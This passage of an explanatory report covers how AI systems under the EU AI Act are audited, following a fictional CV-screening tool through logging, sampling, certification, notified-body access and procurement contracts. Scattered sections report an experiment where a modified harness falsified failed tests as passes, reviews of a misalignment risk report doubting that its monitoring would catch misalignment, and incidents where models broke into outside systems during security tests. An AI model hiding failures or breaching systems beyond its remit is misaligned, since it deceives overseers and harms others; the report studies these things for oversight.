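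Where the second system gets its data also matters. In one experiment, a modified harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The log of messages to the model contained the same false result. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because the operating system had recorded that the test failed. For the CV tool, a copy of the review log on a second server would be just as vulnerable to false entries. The mail server's record is better because the server creates it when it sends the email.

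Outside checkpoints are easy to add. The CV company could send each day's latest code and entry count to the employer or a timestamping service. The recipient would not need to see any applications. The mail log needs the same protection if the auditor doesn't trust the employer.

Approvals need to be logged more precisely. If a recruiter clicks "approve all" on a list that refreshes every minute, the log should record the applications on the list when she clicked. A sound approval record would contain each application number, the final decision, the recruiter and the time. The hold in the mail module could then check each rejection against this record before sending it. Zhao and colleagues accept batch approval as long as the record fixes the batch's contents. They are concerned that asking for a click on every action may encourage automation bias.

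### Privacy, storage and access

Keeping a second record creates a second set of personal data. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields the decision rule needs and limiting access and retention. For the CV tool, these fields would be the application number, the message type and the time, but not the text of the email. The review log also shows how many seconds each recruiter spent on each applicant, so the employer is monitoring staff as well as software. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.

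Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, warns that when personal data is replaced with hashes, people can guess the original data if it has few possible values. For example, a century contains about 36,500 dates of birth, and a laptop can hash them all almost instantly. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing prevents this. It also helps with deletion, because the company can erase the personal data and the random value without breaking the chain of hashes.

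The storage needed depends on how much the second system records. In the test with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues needed a second record 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. Their own copy was 2.78 times the size of those records, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. A list of sent emails takes up far less space.

Getting access to the logs may be the hardest problem for the provider. The provider advertises that recruiters review every rejection, but the employer holds the mail log and perhaps the review log too. Articles 19 and 26(6) require each party to keep the logs it controls, but don't give the provider a right to see the employer's records. The contract has to create that right, or name an auditor who can match the logs on the employer's premises and report only the results. Ojewale and colleagues suggest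 more limited sharing, where one organisation gives another a signed reference to a log entry with a few non-sensitive fields, such as the model version. The recipient can confirm which entry the sender means, but can't tell whether entries are missing.

### Tools that record evidence while a system runs

Several recent proposals are meant to produce this evidence automatically. Ojewale and colleagues' library records human approvals and exceptions in the same chained log as training runs and deployments. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that labels log entries with the AI Act articles they relate to, and was written largely by the platform's makers. Abak's AIREP is an experimental format that keeps separate records of a decision, the instruction that follows, its execution and the observed effect.

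| Proposal | Who writes the record | What its developers have shown | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | The company's own tools and staff | A working library that attaches to common training and serving software | Use in a real investigation; the bank and hospital examples are hypothetical |
| Naik and colleagues | Code inside the application | One illustrative loan-approval assistant, from request to exported evidence file | Whether it would reveal missing events, or satisfy an authority |
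| Abak | Each component, with an optional outside witness | Software that passes its own release tests, and an outside developer's verifier that gave the expected answer in 17 of 18 cases | Speed, storage growth and use in production |
| Dai and colleagues | A program outside the harness | Measured detection of altered and missing entries | Agents other than coding agents, and longer tasks |

Naik and colleagues describe Traccia's output as a "tamperproof chain of compliance documentation", but their example supports only a weaker claim. The platform exports a file with a hash, so a recipient can detect later changes. But the entries come from code inside the application, so the file will omit any event that this code misses. An "Article 14" label on an entry shows that somebody recorded a human decision, but it is little evidence that the person examined the case. The platform also deletes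 raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, so a company would need to check that its plan keeps them for at least six months.

Abak is more careful about these limits, stating that valid signatures do not establish that a report is true. The separate record types would help with the CV tool, because "the recruiter stopped the rejection" could mean that she clicked the override button, that the mail module received the instruction, or that the applicant got no rejection email. Each needs its own record. Abak attributes the one disagreement in the outside verifier's results to a mistake in the expected answers. Another developer has written software that produces AIREP records, but for an older version of the format, so nobody has yet shown that independently written software for producing and checking records works together on the same version.

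## How auditors and notified bodies test the evidence

Suppose one employer using the fictional CV tool sends 30,000 rejections a year, and each one creates an entry in both the review log and the mail log. An auditor can't study them all by hand and has to decide which records to open, which people to question and which tests to repeat. Another auditor who chose differently might reach a different conclusion.

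### An assessment in order

The auditor starts by writing down the scope. For the promise of recruiter review, the scope covers version 2 of the oversight policy, the employer, the twelve months from October 2026, and every release the employer used in that time. The releases are easy to forget, but the hold that stops unreviewed rejections may work in release 3.4.1 and fail in a later one.

The auditor then reads the policy, the technical documentation and the evidence chain, mainly to decide what to examine later. In the chain described earlier, the bulk action got past the hold in release 3.4. If somebody has since marked the corrective action as finished without attaching a new test result, the auditor will first test whether the bulk action still gets past the hold.

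Interviews reveal practices that nobody wrote down. Almost anyone will say yes when asked whether they follow the policy, so it helps to ask a recruiter to demonstrate how she gets through fifty applications on a busy afternoon. If she mentions that a temporary colleague uses her account when she is away, the name in the log is no longer good evidence of who did the review. The auditor should then look for records that confirm what she said, such as log-ins to her account during her holiday.

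In a walkthrough, the auditor follows a single case along the whole chain before testing many. For an application that the employer rejected on 12 October, for example, the auditor starts from the policy, finds the control and the function that carry it out, and checks that the test archive has three blocked attempts for the release in use that day. The settings history shows that the hold was on. The review log shows that a listed recruiter rejected the application at 16:02, but the mail log shows that the email left at 14:04. The auditor learns that the mail server records universal time, two hours behind German summer time, so the email left two minutes after the decision. Without the walkthrough, an automatic comparison would have flagged every rejection sent within two hours of its review as a violation.

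After the walkthrough, the auditor examines a sample, using the arithmetic explained below. The auditor also repeats some tests instead of relying on the recorded results. To test the hold, the auditor logs in as an ordinary recruiter, confirms the release number, and tries to send an unreviewed rejection by each known route and by one that the test plan left out. The result is clear because the email is either sent or not. Repeated tests of the tool's recommendations are harder to judge, since a language model may answer differently on a second run. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, because without a set limit any result could be accepted as close enough.

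Finally, the auditor writes up each finding, stating the requirement, the record and the discrepancy between them, and gives the company a chance to correct factual errors.

### What sixty sampled rejections prove

Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the 30,000 rejections at random and finds that a recruiter properly reviewed every one. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of drawing 60 cases without a failure would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. The rate at which that chance falls to 5% is:

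p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.0487

The sample therefore rules out a failure rate above 4.87% with 95% confidence. But up to about 1,460 of the 30,000 rejections could still have gone out unreviewed. Larger samples lower this limit slowly.

| Random sample without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Unreviewed rejections that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 1,460 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 300 |
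| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 90 |

No practical sample can show that every rejection was reviewed. If only one of the 30,000 rejections had gone unreviewed, the auditor would have to draw 28,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. One genuine failure among the 60 sampled rejections would contradict the claim and raise the highest plausible failure rate to 7.7%, or about 2,300 rejections.

Auditors mostly don't need sampling to test this promise, because a computer can match all 30,000 emails against the review log in seconds. They can instead use samples for questions that need judgement, such as whether a recruiter's written reason relates to the CV.

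The auditor should draw the sample from the mail log. The review log contains only rejections recorded as reviewed, so a sample from it would miss any emails that bypassed the recruiters.

Random selection can also be a poor way to find a fault that the auditor already suspects. If 300 unreviewed rejections all came from an overnight batch, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them 55% of the time. The auditor would find the fault at once by checking a few cases from that batch. The auditor could not use those cases to estimate the failure rate elsewhere, so they should be reported separately from the random sample.

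### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants who sign assurance reports don't usually attach a percentage to their conclusions, and neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a fixed sample size. To give reasonable assurance about recruiter review, a practitioner would probably test the hold, match the two logs in full, check the settings history and sample the written reasons. The practitioner could then report that, in all material respects, recruiters had reviewed the employer's rejections as the policy requires.

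For limited assurance, interviews and a comparison of monthly totals might be enough. The practitioner would then report finding nothing to suggest that recruiters had failed to review the rejections. A hurried reader could mistake this for a conclusion that recruiters had reviewed them. In the previous section's example, the monthly totals differed by only eight, although 15 emails had no matching review.

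Because of materiality, even the stronger conclusion isn't proof of "every".

### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit

In an audit for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, auditors use many of the same techniques on the whole organisation. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's guide for its clients, divides the first audit into two stages.

Stage 1 usually takes two days. The auditor checks that the required documents exist, talks to senior managers, and reviews how the company assesses its AI risks. One of the main documents is the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen and explains why it included or left out each one. The auditor reports any problems that need attention and plans the second visit. That visit goes ahead only after someone else at the certifier has reviewed the Stage 1 work.

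At Stage 2, the auditors check whether people follow the documents. By then, the company must have completed at least one internal audit and one management review. The auditors also run functional tests of controls, using representative samples that reflect how many AI products the company sells or how many people use them. One test could be an attempt to send an unreviewed rejection, but the guide doesn't require the sample to include any particular product.

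Surveillance visits normally follow every six months, and renewal every three years. LRQA warns clients that a clean result in an area doesn't mean it has no problems, because auditors work from samples.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets AI-specific requirements for certifiers, including on auditors' competence, in addition to the general requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1. These rules should make it less likely that an auditor who has only examined office procedures will assess an AI developer.

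### When a notified body may see data, run tests or open the model

An assessment under Annex VII of the AI Act does cover a particular system. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the notified body's powers increase in steps:

1. It examines the technical documentation.
2. It gets full access to the training, validation and test datasets where this is relevant, limited to what its tasks require. Access can be remote, with security safeguards.
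3. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
4. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must itself carry out adequate tests, "as appropriate".
5. It gets access to the model, including the relevant parameters, only if three conditions hold. The access must be necessary to assess conformity, all other reasonable means of verification must have proved insufficient, and the body must give reasons for its request. The law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

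The last step probably concerns the model's internals. A notified body can hardly run its own tests without sending inputs to the system and seeing the outputs, so it should be able to do both at the fourth step.

The CV tool takes the internal route, but suppose it needed a notified body, and that a filter hidden in the training script had removed 9,000 applications, mostly from women. The technical documentation would contain a quality report on 120,000 applications, and a body with access to the dataset would count 120,000 rows and find the report accurate. It could then ask for the training-run record and discover that only 111,000 rows had reached the model. If the record had no row count, the body could require the provider to repeat the run under supervision, or it could test the tool on applications from women and men. It would have a good chance of finding the problem without examining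 the model's weights.

The steps work less well for the language model that the provider bought from another company. The provider can't hand over parameters it has never had, and Annex VII has no separate procedure for obtaining them from the supplier.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits of the quality management system, though the annex sets no interval. It may enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its AI systems, and may test certified systems again.

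| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit, as LRQA describes it | Annex VII assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The organisation's AI management system | The quality management system and the technical documentation of a particular AI system |
| Datasets | Whatever the auditor samples within the agreed scope | Full access where relevant and necessary |
| Tests | Functional tests of sampled controls | More tests by the provider, then by the body itself |
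| Inside the model | No special right of access | Last resort, on a reasoned request |
| Changes | The company applies for significant changes to the certificate's scope | The body assesses any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose |
| Result | A certificate for the management system | A certificate for the AI system's technical documentation |

### How much access is enough?

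Under Annex VII, access to the model is a last resort, but many researchers would grant it much earlier. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors learn too little from black-box access, which only lets them send a system inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access to the weights and internal calculations, auditors can search much more efficiently for inputs that make the system fail, study how it reaches its answers, or train it a little further to find out what it could be made to do. The paper also called for access to related information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

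Developers worry about leaks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These concerns are reasonable, but they also give a company a respectable excuse to withhold embarrassing information.

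*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests compromises between scrutiny and confidentiality. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or software could summarise material that nobody outside the company may see. The public could get a shortened report while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full one. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how thorough an audit was.

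| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an interface; selected internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the system's internals; sample logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
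| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They acknowledge that people in some other fields wouldn't call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, because the auditors largely accept the company's statements without verifying them.

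The levels would be far too expensive for the CV tool. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. By comparison, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of €7,500 for assessing one system under the AI Act.

The access an auditor needs also depends on the claim. The mail log is more useful than the CV tool's model for checking whether a recruiter opened last Tuesday's applications, because the model's weights don't contain that information. White-box access matters most when the concern is something ordinary tests may miss, such as an ability that a model has but rarely displays.

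### Accepting a conclusion without accepting its evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with different amounts of access. One review concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. On this subject, Anthropic made eight numbered claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026), covering its models' hidden abilities, their alignment and the safeguards around them, and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. The previous rating had been "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report.

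Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm rather than because they trusted the alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

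The summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" is accurate but omits the reason, which limits how long the conclusion holds. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, even if Anthropic's safeguards are unchanged.

The same thing could happen with the CV tool. Suppose a small employer rejects ten applicants a month and the owner reads every CV herself. An auditor might well believe that somebody reviews every rejection but find no proof that the software's hold works. The promise would be true for now, but the employer couldn't rely on it after hiring three recruiters and receiving 2,000 applications. A good report would give separate verdicts on the claim and on the evidence the company offered for it.

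Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, relying solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review fell short of AAL-1, which includes running tests on the model. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

METR also reviewed another part of the August report, on AI that speeds up AI research, with access to the private version and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

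*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what the private version added to the public one. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little indication that the estimate was so close to two. Brinsa objects that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence behind it. Anthropic could redact non-public information, though METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted.

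Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit the risk of loss of control, because companies don't make standardised claims about it that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. If so, other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what a good test would be, and an auditor's confidential judgement is a poor substitute for publishing it. The promises about the CV tool are much easier to audit because people know how to compare two lists of emails, even if they may argue over what counts as a review.

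### Independence and competence

Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

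METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low. That counts in METR's favour, but nobody knows what a reviewer less close to Anthropic would have written with the same access.

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe waiting periods before moving between audit firms and AI developers. Under their proposal, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

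Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars them from consultancy that would conflict with that independence. Under Annex VII, the provider chooses the body but must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor.

Article 31 also requires staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI system and data. This may be difficult, because one assessment can require a statistician, a security tester, a lawyer and someone who knows the field where people will use the system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors. A body that relies on subcontractors still needs enough expertise to notice their mistakes.

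It isn't yet clear how many notified bodies will be available when the high-risk requirements start to apply in December 2027. Providers can look up designated bodies in the Commission's NANDO database. They should check that the designation covers the AI Act and their kind of system, because long experience with lifts or medical devices doesn't by itself qualify a body to assess face recognition.

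### Using language models to review the files

Language models can read a technical file in minutes, and Marino and colleagues tested how well ten of them judge compliance with the AI Act from such documentation. They had a model write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of invented high-risk systems, including hiring tools, with two-thirds of the extracts meant to violate a particular article of the Act. Three legal experts scored each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and the models then did the same.

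The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 extracts. Its weighted kappa, a version of the data section's agreement measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.863. That is a good result, although coming within one point is an easy test on a five-point scale. A program that gave every extract a 4 would do so for 61% of the experts' individual scores.

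Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54% of the extracts higher than the experts did and fewer than 2% of them lower, so an auditor who relied on it would accept weak files. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its scores less accurate overall.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. But the experts agreed only moderately with one another, and their scores for one extract about credit scoring were 1, 5 and 5. So beyond a certain point, a higher score on this benchmark would show only that a model more closely matched the preferences of a small group of lawyers.

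The bigger problem is that the models judged documents and could not check whether they were true. A well-written description of the CV tool's hold could earn a 5 whether or not the hold works. Marino and colleagues also warn that companies could write their files to get high scores from the model. In one section of Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the misalignment assessment. This review may catch weak arguments, but it is hard to count as outside scrutiny because the assessment concerns Claude models.

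Models can also search large sets of records, though the AI reader in Dai and colleagues' experiment missed about half of the altered ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts, relying on a search by an AI agent, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across these while assembling records for METR and found a fourth incident in them.

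Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all the known cases again is a useful check, but with only four cases, a search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

For the CV tool, an auditor could have a model sort 10,000 of the reasons recruiters wrote for their rejections. A person would then read every reason the model flagged and a random 300 of those it cleared. If all 300 were sound, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the cleared reasons were unsound.

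## What customers ask suppliers to prove

Suppose a hospital is considering using the fictional CV tool to screen applicants for nursing jobs. Unlike a notified body, the hospital has no legal power to demand datasets or order extra tests. But it will have duties as a deployer, and it can't carry them out properly without records only the supplier holds.

Under Article 26, as reproduced by the European Commission, the hospital must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the tool, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must inform the supplier and the authority and stop using the tool. To notice a problem, the hospital needs to know how the tool normally performs, for instance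 how many suitable applicants it rejects.

### What the law gives a buyer

The supplier's instructions for use must contain some of this. The list on the European Commission's *Article 13* page includes the tool's tested accuracy, circumstances that could reduce it, known risks and any changes the supplier has planned in advance. Results for specific groups and information about the training data are required only when appropriate. Article 13 therefore entitles the hospital to an accuracy figure but not to the test report behind it.

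Article 25 gives stronger rights to companies that become the provider, for example by putting their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must help them with technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Ordinary deployers aren't entitled to this help. The hospital could get it by selling the tool under its own name, but it would then take on all the provider's duties. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs also becomes a provider, but it can't claim this help if the chatbot's supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

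The same article requires the CV tool's provider to have a written agreement with its language model supplier that sets out the information and access the provider needs to comply. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the Act doesn't specify what the parties must share. A provider that reaches a model through a cloud service may have a contract only with the cloud company. The hospital isn't a party to any of these agreements, but it can ask whether they exist and what the provider may pass on. Its access to most other evidence depends on its own contract with the provider, so it should ask before signing.

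### Questions that produce records

Many purchases begin with a questionnaire. Any supplier can answer yes to "Do you ensure human oversight?" Buyers learn more by asking, "Which release blocks a rejection that no person has reviewed, how did you test this, and which system recorded the result?" Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to have suppliers state each claim so that it can be checked, name the writer of every record, and say whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain that record.

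The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a ready-made questionnaire, AI-CAIQ, based on its AI Controls Matrix. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026), Manimbo and Sigman explain that a supplier can reach Level 2 of the alliance's STAR for AI scheme, which they describe as independently validated, by combining ISO/IEC 42001 certification with AI-CAIQ and a scoring service called Valid-AI-ted. The hospital can use the answers to compare suppliers and find topics it had forgotten, but a good score for written answers is weak evidence that release 3.4.1 holds back a rejection.

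After the questionnaire, the hospital should ask for a small number of records. The table shows what it could request for each promise.

| Promise | Weak answer | Record to ask for | Does it concern this product and version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reviews every rejection | The oversight policy or an organisation chart | Results of attempts to send an unreviewed rejection by every route; a sample log with a field for the reviewer | Compare the release number with the one on the hospital's trial installation, and repeat an attempt there |
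| We check our data | "We use diverse, high-quality data" | The quality report and the training-run record | Compare the hash and row count in both, then the model fingerprint in the run record with the one for the release on sale |
| We test for bias | A badge, or one line saying "passed" | The full test record, with counts, unknowns and error rates for each group | Check the release, the cut-off score the hospital will use, and the kinds of job tested |

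Buyers also give weak answers about their own oversight. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisation chart is not an oversight control. It recommends keeping records of the named reviewer, what authority that person has, what triggers an intervention, who handles it next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the review promise, the hospital has to create most of these records itself because the recruiters are its staff.

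Suppose the salesperson offers release 3.6 but attaches the bias test results for release 3.4.1. The old results may still be useful if the supplier changed only the colour of a menu. The hospital should ask which versions of the model, prompt, index and threshold each release uses. If any differ, the supplier should repeat the test or explain why the change couldn't affect the result. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital can ask to watch the supplier calculate the model's fingerprint, or send the same CVs to the trial and live systems and compare the answers.

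A single accuracy figure can also hide weak results. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking for results from each data source and comparing them with those of a trivial rule. They reran a benchmark of methods that flag AI agents with more permissions than they need. One method scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, but its scores on six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of them it did slightly worse than flagging everything. A hiring tool's accuracy can mislead in a similar way. If a quarter of applicants are suitable, software that rejects everyone is right 75% of the time.

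### Reading the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The supplier may answer several of the hospital's questions at once by sending its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate shows that an outside certifier found a working management system for AI within a stated scope. Manimbo and Sigman, whose firm Schellman sells these certifications, say the scope includes the company's role, the function the AI supports, and the systems and components covered.

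Suppose the certificate's scope is "Development and provision of the StaffPlanner scheduling system, Munich." The certificate doesn't cover the CV tool, even though it comes from the same company and perhaps the same office. If the scope names the CV tool but lists the company only as a user of AI, the certifier may not have assessed how the company develops it. A broad phrase such as "AI-enabled HR products" doesn't make clear whether the tool is included, so the hospital should ask the certifier, or ask the supplier in writing.

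The hospital should also request the statement of applicability, because a company can share responsibility for a control with another company or exclude it, as Manimbo and Sigman explain. The CV tool's provider might have left controls over model development to its language-model supplier, in which case the certificate provides little evidence about them. The hospital should also check the expiry date, the certifier's accreditation, and whether the tool's provider has added products since the last audit. The certificate probably won't include a version number, so the hospital still needs the test results for the release it is buying.

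### Testing the tool on the buyer's own applicants

The supplier's bias test covered office jobs at three German employers and found that the tool wrongly rejected 92 of 620 suitable applicants, or about 15%. A hospital could be misled if it reads this as a forecast for nurses, because most of the suitable people in the test were men and most of the hospital's applicants are women.

If 85% of the hospital's suitable applicants are women, and the tool wrongly rejects women and men at the same rates as in that test, the expected rate is:

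0.85 × 35% + 0.15 × 10% ≈ 31%

To find out, the hospital takes 400 old nursing applications that it has a legal basis to reuse and has never given to the supplier, because the supplier trains its model on customers' old applications. Two senior nurses judge the applications without seeing the tool's recommendations and agree that 100 applicants are suitable. Before the test, the hospital writes down that the tool may reject no more than 15% of these 100 applicants.

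The tool rejects 31. The Wilson interval from the section on human oversight runs from roughly 23% to 41%, so the tool clearly exceeds the limit, even though the supplier's 15% was accurate for the people it had tested. The hospital can refuse the tool, ask for a different threshold, or have the supplier retrain it. Lowering the threshold would accept some of the suitable applicants the tool now rejects, but also more unsuitable ones, so the hospital should measure both kinds of error after any change.

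A small clinic may not be able to run a test this informative. If it has only 20 suitable applicants and the tool rejects three, the measured rate is also 15%, but the interval runs from 5% to 36%. Five clinics could pool their cases, provided they also check each clinic's results separately in case the tool works much worse at one of them.

The hospital should test the tool as its recruiters will use it, with the same settings and permissions. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) argues that a demonstration on a separate connection to the model doesn't show how the finished service behaves. Zava also says the buyer should control the test cases and how they are judged. If the hospital sends the supplier all 400 applications in advance, the supplier could tune the tool to them, perhaps in good faith. The hospital can share the failures afterwards and keep some unused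 cases to test the next release.

### What a contract can require

Two sets of government contract terms show how a buyer can turn these requests into contractual rights. Public bodies can adopt the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). In the US, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the federal government's purchasing, has written its own clause. It applies when the government buys products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The US column also draws on Zava's account and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

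| | EU model clauses | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary working document, not an official Commission position | Agency policy, effective 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking to follow |
| Tests | Supplier tests before delivery against thresholds fixed in advance, and in the buyer's environment on request | Government may run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users |
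| Documents | Technical documentation that lets the buyer or a third party assess compliance, including signed and dated test reports | Subcontractors' attestations and records of how the contractor vetted them |
| Logs | Supplier keeps those it controls for the whole contract, then hands them over; live access is optional | Summary of recorded actions, model choices, sources and reviewers' access, as far as the system records them |
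| Changes | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Notice within seven days of identifying a harmful change; time to test a replacement model |
| If something is wrong | Supplier must fix defects that an audit finds by a reasonable deadline, or it is in default | Government may suspend use at any time |

The EU clauses would give the hospital more documents. They also let it audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, interview staff, visit the premises and publish the conclusions. The hospital pays its own auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes no fee if the audit shows that the supplier broke its obligations.

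However, the buyer has to fill in some of the most important parts in annexes, including the required accuracy and any extra oversight measures. If the hospital signs with the accuracy annex empty, it has no agreed figure to enforce. The supplier must keep its risk and test records current, but only has to update the technical documentation and instructions when it makes a substantial modification. The hospital would be safer requiring those updates with every release that affects recommendations or oversight.

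The clauses on data assume that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets, but the CV tool's provider doesn't have that access for its bought-in language model. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells found the 2025 update very minor and complained that the accompanying commentary does little to explain how to apply the clauses. Even so, an IAPP article describes the clauses as an increasingly common reference for private contracts. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a lighter version for AI that isn't high-risk.

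The GSA clause is strongest where it lets the government produce its own evidence. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for testing the live system, and the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Written evidence under the clause is weaker because an attestation is just another claim. The clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data. A developer that supplies a model's weights but never handles government data would seem to fall outside this definition, even though it knows the most about how it trained the model.

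In the US, a 2024 health department rule required developers of certified health-record software to give users a fixed list of facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as how they selected the training data and tested for fairness. A fixed list makes products easier to compare, though it doesn't ensure good results. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement, so US hospitals should check the current certification criteria before relying on it.

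### How much a very large buyer could get

The drafts of the GSA clause give a public view of a negotiation that usually happens in private. In March 2026 the GSA wanted a licence to use contractors' AI systems for any lawful government purpose, and a ban on foreign AI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft, written after heavy criticism from industry, narrowed the licence and replaced the ban with a preference for American models. The June draft also stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

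After more than 75 further comments, the final clause keeps the government's right to run tests, and the government no longer loses its right to suspend a model once the contractor has fixed the problem. But several duties require only "reasonable" or "best" efforts. If a buyer as large as the US government accepted that wording, a single hospital will struggle to get firm guarantees from a large supplier, though it may do better with a small one that needs the sale.

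### Keeping the evidence current after the purchase

The hospital can rerun its acceptance test on every release, using the same applications and some new ones. It should also watch the live tool for changes, such as a sudden rise in recommended rejections, and tell the supplier what it finds.

Customers need warning of changes to an AI system. Under the GSA clause, as Zava describes it, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The seven-day notice of harmful changes is of limited help because the period starts only when the contractor identifies the change. By then, a tool that screens applicants may have been wrongly rejecting people for weeks.

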